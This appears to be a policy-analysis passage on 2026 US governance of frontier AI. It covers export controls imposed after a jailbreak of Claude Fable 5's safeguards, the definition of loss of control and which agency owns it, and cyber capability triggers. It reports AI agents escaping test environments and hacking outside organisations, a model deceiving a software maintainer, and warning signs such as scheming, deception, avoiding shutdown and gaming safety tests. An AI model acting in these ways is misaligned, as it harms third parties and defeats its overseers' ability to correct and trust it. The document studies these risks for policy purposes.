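Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, according to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account appears in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.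 Officials could not use Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days earlier, to force Anthropic to comply, because the order made government testing of models voluntary.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, quotes Lutnick's demand that Anthropic apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the two models. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

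Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases.

Lutnick cited two authorities, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

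- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

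BIS has separate catch-all rules for nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, and each lets it send letters. Lutnick relied on none of them. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), his stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He did not explain what those users would do with them, and the rule he used lists only a few countries, which hardly justified cutting off people in Canada. Mayer Brown's lawyers found a factual basis for concern in the models' reported hacking abilities, but they found no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner.

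Amazon's jailbreak prompted the letter, and the two sides disagreed about its importance. Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that every one could produce the same attack demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave almost no uplift, because anyone could have got the code elsewhere.

Anthropic had a stake in this finding, but others could check it because several of the models were publicly available. The finding doesn't fully resolve the government's concern, because by Anthropic's own account the underlying model could find and exploit flaws better than nearly all human experts. Officials could reasonably accept that the first jailbreak was minor and still worry about what the next one would give users access to.

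### What changed in 18 days

Negotiations started almost immediately. On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, what evidence supported the claim about military intelligence, whether Commerce had skipped the process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and what criteria it would use to restore access.

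Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable, the version for the public. This order is normal in export control, where officials care a great deal about who the customer is as well as how dangerous the product is, because Mythos had a short list of known users.

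On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the final letter based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

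Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. For future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power.

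The underlying model was apparently no less capable on 1 July than on 12 June. Anthropic had closed one gap in its safeguards and made the government promises that went far beyond that gap. Some of these promises built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the letter does not fully explain them. But CAISI could not have forced Anthropic to make any of them.

During the episode, Commerce enforced a stop without publishing the level of capability that would trigger one, the reverse of the 2024 Homeland Security report. Other developers could not tell whether their own models would be next. As a remedy, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical limits for AI models under 0Y521, an existing holding category for items it wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that automates the analysis of satellite and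 aerial images.

### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model runs on servers Anthropic rents, and the customer receives an answer but not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the deemed-export rule probably does not cover this exchange, even if the customer is a foreigner in Ohio, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

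Commerce's best response may be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can gradually copy a model's abilities, access starts to look like a slow release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The comparison favours Anthropic, although it would be weaker if distillation proved much easier than reverse engineering.

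BIS's record also supports the objection. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

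Rozenshtein considers whether Commerce could have restricted something narrower. The weights fit the law best, but controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them, perhaps including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce could instead treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, an approach that would suit CBRN weapons rather well. An answer explaining how to produce a listed pathogen might count as an export of technology under entries that have existed for decades, much as Zhang and Henderson think a model's answers could be Restricted Data. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

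He also could not easily have used the 2025 entry for model weights. It was still formally on the list, but his administration had disavowed it, and ordinary users of Fable never receive the weights.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable into its legal software, challenged the export controls in court on 23 June. It had lost access to the model because it employs developers in Canada. The company argued that no export classification covers access to models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court much less to decide.

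The text of the regulations seems to support the objection more than the government's case. That made no difference on the evening of 12 June, because a company facing criminal penalties has little reason to keep a model running while its lawyers argue about the meaning of "release". A legally doubtful licence requirement can still stop a model for a few weeks, though it might not last if a developer were willing to challenge it.

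Commerce's next rule on remote access had a firmer legal basis. In November 2026 it began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed places. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule controls remote use by licensing the chips, which physically cross a border, so officials do not have to prove that remote use is itself an export. BIS (2026) credited the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS evidently did not control the work, even though it has the mandate and the export-control specialists.

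Four months after Washington treated access to a model as an export, Beijing's draft did the opposite. Chinese companies would need a licence to install a restricted model on foreign servers, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Allowing remote access without a licence suits China's commercial interests, since its developers are trying to win customers abroad.

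### A weapons tool outside its category

The June letter from BIS took two frontier models offline. It is the best evidence so far for the second premise of the institutional explanation, that CBRN came with working institutions. BIS is older than the Countering WMD Office and CAISI, and it had a mandate, staff and, most importantly, the legal power to make a company act within hours. That power descends from the catch-all controls that followed Iraq's weapons purchases. The Countering WMD Office could only recommend limits on AI, and CAISI could only ask for access to models.

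The same case weakens the argument that existing institutions led governments to focus on CBRN. Officials were worried about hacking and cited a rule about military intelligence, and the export control still worked. BIS had been extending its catch-all controls beyond CBRN since at least 2007, so CBRN weapons no longer had an exclusive legal advantage when governments began writing AI triggers in 2023. If officials gave most of their early attention to CBRN, it was not because they lacked legal tools for other risks. Expertise and ready-made tasks are more likely explanations, since a licence requirement is useful only after someone has decided which risks to address.

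Export controls would still be hard to apply to loss of control. Officials could perhaps invoke the broad power over emerging technologies for a model that resists shutdown, but the rule on military intelligence applies only if there is a hostile user, and both require an export. Anthropic's American customers lost access in June only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners, and with better identity checks it could have kept serving them. Even if the company had withdrawn the model from the market completely, its American employees could still have run it internally, where a loss of control might well begin.

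## Loss of control as a risk without a responsible agency

Export controls would do little about a model that stopped obeying its own developer. The fourth premise of the institutional explanation is that no agency was responsible for loss of control when governments chose their first AI triggers in 2023 and 2024.

### What counts as loss of control

People have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut it down. The definition is about what people can still do, however much or little damage the system has caused. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to run its computers. Several things could go wrong:

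| Problem | What happens | Who or what drives the harm | Can anyone stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An employee tells the agent to leak patient records, and it obeys | The employee | Yes |
| Accident | The agent misreads an instruction and deletes the appointment list | A mistake | Yes, staff switch it off and restore a backup |
| Cyberattack | Outsiders break in and take over the agent | The outsiders | Yes, though at first perhaps only the attackers |
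| Loss of control | The agent carries on after staff tell it to stop, and they have no way to make it stop | The system itself | No |

These problems can overlap. An accident becomes a loss of control if staff cannot end it, and someone who steals a powerful model may lose control of it. An uncontrolled agent might also break into other computers, and the officials who find the intrusion may not know at first whether a person is behind it.

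Official definitions differ on how severe a loss of control must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes and adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a far lower threshold, which includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that could cover minor failures, such as a chatbot replying in French after a user asks for English.

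Apollo Research's playbook, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), was an attempt to sort this out. They first checked whether other industries had a definition to borrow, and found that American regulators already use "loss of control" for a skidding car, an aircraft that leaves its flight path, a runaway nuclear reaction and a leak of personal data. They then took 12 AI scenarios from the literature and placed each on two scales, for how severe it would be and how hard it would be to interrupt. From the result they derived three degrees:

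- **Deviation:** an event that causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** an event that is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Deviations cause less economic damage than the Department of Homeland Security's threshold for national-level events. This cutoff is sensible because it ties a new risk to a measure officials already know. The placement of individual scenarios is rougher because Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both scales, which are themselves arbitrary.

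### The US government and the five tests

The table below applies the five tests of a bureaucratic home to loss of control in the United States. The best candidate in both periods is the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI.

| Test | End of 2024 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Partly. A presidential memorandum told the institute to test for dangerous autonomous behaviour | No. The memorandum is gone, and CAISI's published duties omit loss of control |
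| Staff and money | Barely. The institute was small and had many other tasks | Barely. CAISI has $10 million a year for everything it does |
| Expertise | Partly. The institute had hired some specialists | Partly. Most specialists work for companies, universities and non-profits |
| Usable legal instrument | No. Developers gave access voluntarily | No. BIS can restrict exports, but a developer can still run the model in-house |
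| Seat in interagency decisions | Partly. The institute was to report its findings to the president | Unclear. CAISI staff report informally to a White House office |

When President Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed the evasion of human control among AI's dangers, the institute did not yet exist, and even the partial passes would have been failures. The fourth premise therefore holds for the period it describes. It was weakest in the three months after October 2024, when one agency was under orders to test for a related risk.

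### Why the risk was hard to place

Most American security agencies organise their work around people who intend harm. FBI agents investigate suspects, intelligence officers intercept their messages, and diplomats and sanctions officials pressure the governments behind them. If a model resists correction because of how its developer trained it, there may be no suspect, since the developer wanted the model to behave and would probably be the first to ask for help.

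Nuclear security officials instead guard the material. They count, weigh and lock up plutonium because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without such material. The closest equivalent in AI is a model's weights. Guarding them against theft is worthwhile, and Wasil and colleagues recommend it, but it does not protect against a model that its rightful owner is already running.

Weapons offices also had secrets that developers needed, whereas on loss of control the developer has both the system and most of the evidence about it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had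 found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. This is an ordinary commercial concern, but such redactions leave an outside official with little to check even when an assessment is published.

Officials also could not settle the matter by asking experts how likely loss of control was, because the experts disagreed. Wasil and colleagues cite Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues harmful goals of its own, is by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology tries to avoid the dispute by arguing that even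 a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority.

Better measurement would help, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and considers even that word generous. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions), but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on those tests.

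Expert disagreement about loss of control explains less of the slow government response than it seems to. Specialists also disagree about AI bioweapons, yet Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to study them. An agency with a mandate can commission a study of a disputed danger, but no agency is responsible for loss of control, so the disagreement gives everyone a reason to wait.

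### Would officials notice, and what could they do?

Several groups have asked how ready governments are for a loss of control. They relied on imagined scenarios, literature reviews and exercises because none of them could run an experiment.

In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote three scenarios: an AI company loses control of a model that is automating its research, a foreign power steals the weights of a powerful model, and people use a downloadable model to make biological weapons. For each, they asked how federal officials would detect the problem, who would pass on the warning and what anyone could do.

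The invented background to each scenario shows what informed people thought a realistic starting point would be. In the bioweapons story, the US AI Safety Institute has about 20 scientists working on CBRN threats, and national security officials have had several briefings. In the loss-of-control story, officials have heard of runaway AI progress and do not dismiss it, but they rank it below China and AI-enabled weapons. These details are fiction, so they are not evidence of actual staffing in 2024.

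Even the written rules left gaps in detection. Biden's order required developers to report the results of formal safety tests, but if an engineer noticed a worrying ability during development, outside any such test, the company had no duty to tell anyone. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection still relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking.

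The Institute for Security and Technology tried to supply the missing list by borrowing a method from intelligence agencies called indications and warning. Analysts decide in advance which events would precede an attack, such as troops moving to a border, and then watch for them. The institute chose seven signs for AI:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to be aligned
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's operators
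- deception
- attempts to avoid shutdown or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend
- a gradual drift away from intended behaviour

It found that all seven had occurred somewhere in experiments, academic research or real use, but it also acknowledged that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. The two findings are compatible, since warning signs can appear without a loss of control following. They still leave officials in an awkward position, because people soon stop heeding a warning sign that appears constantly and is never followed by the event it warns of.

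Escalation, the step at which a warning reaches someone senior, may be the easiest to get wrong. Wasil and colleagues imagine a junior official who hears that a model can now do AI research. The official may not know whom to tell, and a senior colleague may not see why this is a security matter. A report that a model can help make smallpox is plainly a security matter. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis, and found a gap in policymakers' understanding of the consequences of losing control.

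Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology has since proposed a scale from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for large-scale harm from a system that people cannot correct. An agency could use the scale now, but the institute left concrete countermeasures to later publications.

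Response is the hardest part, since Wasil and colleagues would want the government to halt development and secure the model weights within 48 hours of detecting a runaway system. No agency had a ready power to order these steps in 2024. FEMA's National Preparedness Report, a regular government review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not mention AI risks. Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency office, modelled on the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19.

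Stix and colleagues take a more modest approach that requires no new agency. Because nobody understands a model's abilities and tendencies well enough, they would control where people deploy it, what tools it has, and what it may do without asking. A power company, for example, could give an AI system access to readings from the grid but not to the switches. Existing regulators of electricity, hospitals and aircraft could enforce much of this, which is a good objection to the idea that loss of control needs a single responsible agency. The approach works less well inside an AI company, because no regulator is responsible for AI laboratories as a sector.

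Gruetzemacher asks what to do once prevention has failed. He separates accidental losses of control, such as trading systems that interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial ones, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when the stock market falls sharply, while an adversarial system calls for planned escalation, from closer monitoring and isolation to, in the worst case, shutting down power and other critical infrastructure. Officials would have to contain the system and then remove it completely before turning anything back on.

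Responding to a loss of control would need more cooperation between agencies than almost any other emergency. The Energy Department has emergency powers over the grid, other officials handle communications networks, and private companies own most data centres. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit breakers now without much political difficulty, while the escalation plans need national security authority. Both would be hard to arrange without a lead agency, and his most drastic measures could do so much damage that it would be reckless to wait until a crisis to decide who may order them.

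### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) originally reported the European response to two of the cases. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Benton's *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) puts the number of OpenAI agents in the hundreds.

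Another case occurred in July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer during an exercise by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. Staff later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks.

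Whether these incidents were losses of control depends on the definition. The developers evidently regained control without ruinous cost, so the incidents do not meet the International AI Safety Report's standard, and Stix and colleagues would probably call them deviations. They easily fit Hawley and Blumenthal's definition. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, they could fall anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending on whether a test that touches real systems counts as real use. An official with all of these documents would still not have known whether to declare an emergency.

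The companies had trouble classifying what had happened. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed its incidents on the way the tests were set up and not on the model's aims. It later walked this back, according to a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. The wording matters for deciding who should respond. A misconfigured test is an accident that better engineering may fix. If the model would attack a stranger it knows is real, as the British replay suggests, the problem is in the model and will be present wherever the model is used.

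The White House handled the matter directly. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by early August it was working with companies on safety measures it kept secret, and lawmakers were calling its strategy "ad-hoc". Later that month it finished its voluntary testing framework, which it has not published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, regards the framework as a licensing system in practice, but outsiders do not know which models it covers.

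On 29 September, President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

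The European Commission already had an office to handle the incidents, while people in Washington were still asking which office would do so. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and formally requested information. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the answers. It could open investigations before the end of the month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The effort may still fail, because lawyers dispute whether the AI Office's powers under the EU's AI Act extend to these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) covers the dispute, part of which concerns an exemption for research.

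Allison's model of government predicts that large changes follow an undeniable failure. The incidents led to meetings in Washington, an accord and a secret framework, but no agency was made responsible for loss of control. Allison's defenders could reply that the failure was still deniable because nobody was badly hurt.

### METR's review of Anthropic

With no agency in charge, some of the most detailed outside checking has come from METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August 2026 it published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which in aviation would have been done by a federal board.

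Also in August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of its own models. Its argument about misalignment rests on four separate claims: the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "low", whereas the previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

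Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk as a best guess. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

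If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, the rating may not hold for a more capable one. Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

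The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to its announcement *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic has since given six METR staff employee-like access and given up its veto over their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions.

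Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. Such hires bring a small non-profit people who understand these systems, but they would also make it hard for METR to meet the independence rules that apply to auditors.

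Gyges is right about authority. Of the five tests, METR clearly passes only the one on expertise. It has some staff and money, but no law makes it responsible for the risk, it cannot make a company do anything, and no government department has to include it in a decision. METR's critical findings suggest that it is not simply friendly to the company, but it has no power beyond making such findings.

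### Triggers based on research and general ability

The incidents and the speed of AI progress persuaded many people in the industry that AI development should slow down. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

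They worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, until people can no longer follow the work well enough to correct it. A trigger based on automated research would take effect before that point. It also avoids the hardest problem in testing for loss of control, which is catching a model planning to resist its developer. A tester only needs to find out how much research the model can do.

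Amodei called for a slowdown in September and gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. He compares the embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors come from a regulator that can punish the bank. Blocking training would require a similar regulator, which the United States does not have.

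Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a trigger based on general ability on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text:

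perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity is a single number that is easy to calculate, so it resembles the tensile strength of steel on an export-control list more than most AI triggers do. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it as a trigger would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour during training. If he is right, a company could stay under the limit while building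 a more dangerous agent.

All of these proposals apply to a model that can do AI research or outperform people generally, whatever its CBRN capabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The objection is stronger while the companies also hold the evidence and would help choose the standard of measurement, which is a reason to involve a competent agency.

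### Bills that would assign the job

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would make an agency responsible for evaluating this risk. The Energy Department would have to test advanced models and evaluate how likely they are to cause several kinds of incident, including loss of control. Developers who deployed a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would thus give the department a mandate and a strong legal instrument, in addition to the expertise and supercomputers of its national laboratories.

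The choice of department fits the institutional explanation well. When two senators wanted a department to handle the risk of loss of control, they picked the one responsible for nuclear weapons. Its laboratories have little history of studying deceptive software, but they have experience with dangerous technology, secrecy and large computers, and they already had staff who tested AI models for nuclear risks.

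The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress in 2026, also had a gap on loss of control. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. A rival draft, which Anthropic circulated and Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Mowshowitz considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. For loss of control, the requirement to show imminence is a severe weakness, because the government would have to prove its case with evidence that the developer holds and that experts disagree on how to interpret.

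None of these bills has become law, but the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, created a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI. The committee is to study where advanced AI is heading, including toward systems that match people at most tasks, and to recommend how the department should adopt and oversee it. That gives some senior officials a reason to think about control, but only over the military's own systems. The committee would have no duty or power to respond if a commercial model escaped its developer.

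## Cyber weapons as a second established category

Cyberattacks are a better comparison for CBRN weapons than loss of control, which differs from CBRN in many ways besides the number of offices that handle it. Governments had agencies, secret expertise and routines for both cyberattacks and CBRN weapons before frontier AI. Yet in the United States, triggers for AI-assisted hacking started about a year later than those for CBRN weapons and then went considerably further, so having an established category does not by itself explain how early or how far triggers advanced.

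### A slow start for large agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), founded in 2018, defends civilian agencies and can order them to fix known flaws. When a government hacker finds a flaw in commercial software, a standing interagency board decides whether to tell the manufacturer or keep it secret for use in spying.

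The NSA and CISA had more staff, expertise and influence within government than most weapons offices. They had the same main weakness, though, because neither could order an AI company to test a model or hold one back.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI named hacking alongside CBRN weapons, but most of its cyber tasks were defensive, and it required no report to the president on how models could help attackers. A year later, NSM-25 gave the NSA its own task of testing models for offensive cyber capabilities.

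| Step | CBRN | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order names the danger | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| The president asks for a report on how AI could help attackers | October 2023 | Not in the 2023 order |
| The president tells a specialist agency to develop tests | October 2023 (Energy Department) | October 2024 (NSA) |
| US officials test a frontier model | From April 2024 (nuclear) | By November 2024 |
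| The president tells a named official to decide on a threshold | No public example | June 2026 (director of the NSA) |

The size of the existing agencies did not determine the order, or the NSA would have gone first. AI models were bad at hacking in 2023, but they were also bad at giving advice on CBRN weapons, so weak capability cannot fully explain the gap. No American agency wants a supply of nerve agent, but the NSA collects software flaws for its own use, so mixed motives may have contributed.

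### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave selected technology companies and infrastructure organisations access so they could repair their software first. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview was also the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK AI Security Institute.

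Hacking ability is unusually easy to demonstrate. A tester can build an imitation company network and see whether a model can break into it, whereas fully demonstrating the ability to make a biological weapon would mean making one. Officials who doubted Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview could also look at the flaws the model had found, which software companies then had to fix.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

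President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two months after the announcement. He had called off a signing in May. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes the unsigned draft, under which developers could have given the government access to models up to 90 days before wider release. The final order cut the maximum to 30 days.

The order does not mention Mythos Preview, so the connection is partly an inference from the timing. But in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien note that the order advances several recommendations from "After Mythos", a memo by their organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. People proposing such measures evidently had the model in mind.

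The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA have 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold.
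3. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, the Pentagon.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
5. The government and the developer choose these partners together.

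The order therefore has all three parts of a capability trigger, including the clear consequence that the 2024 Homeland Security report on CBRN lacked. The consequence is mild because a developer can refuse to give access and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a supporting statute, and the order cites none.

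The order leaves it slightly unclear how much the director of the NSA decides. It refers to "such a determination" just after discussing the threshold, so the phrase could mean the threshold alone. Rosen and O'Brien think the director also decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The order gives NIST only a consulting role, in keeping with the reduced role of CAISI, NIST's AI testing unit.

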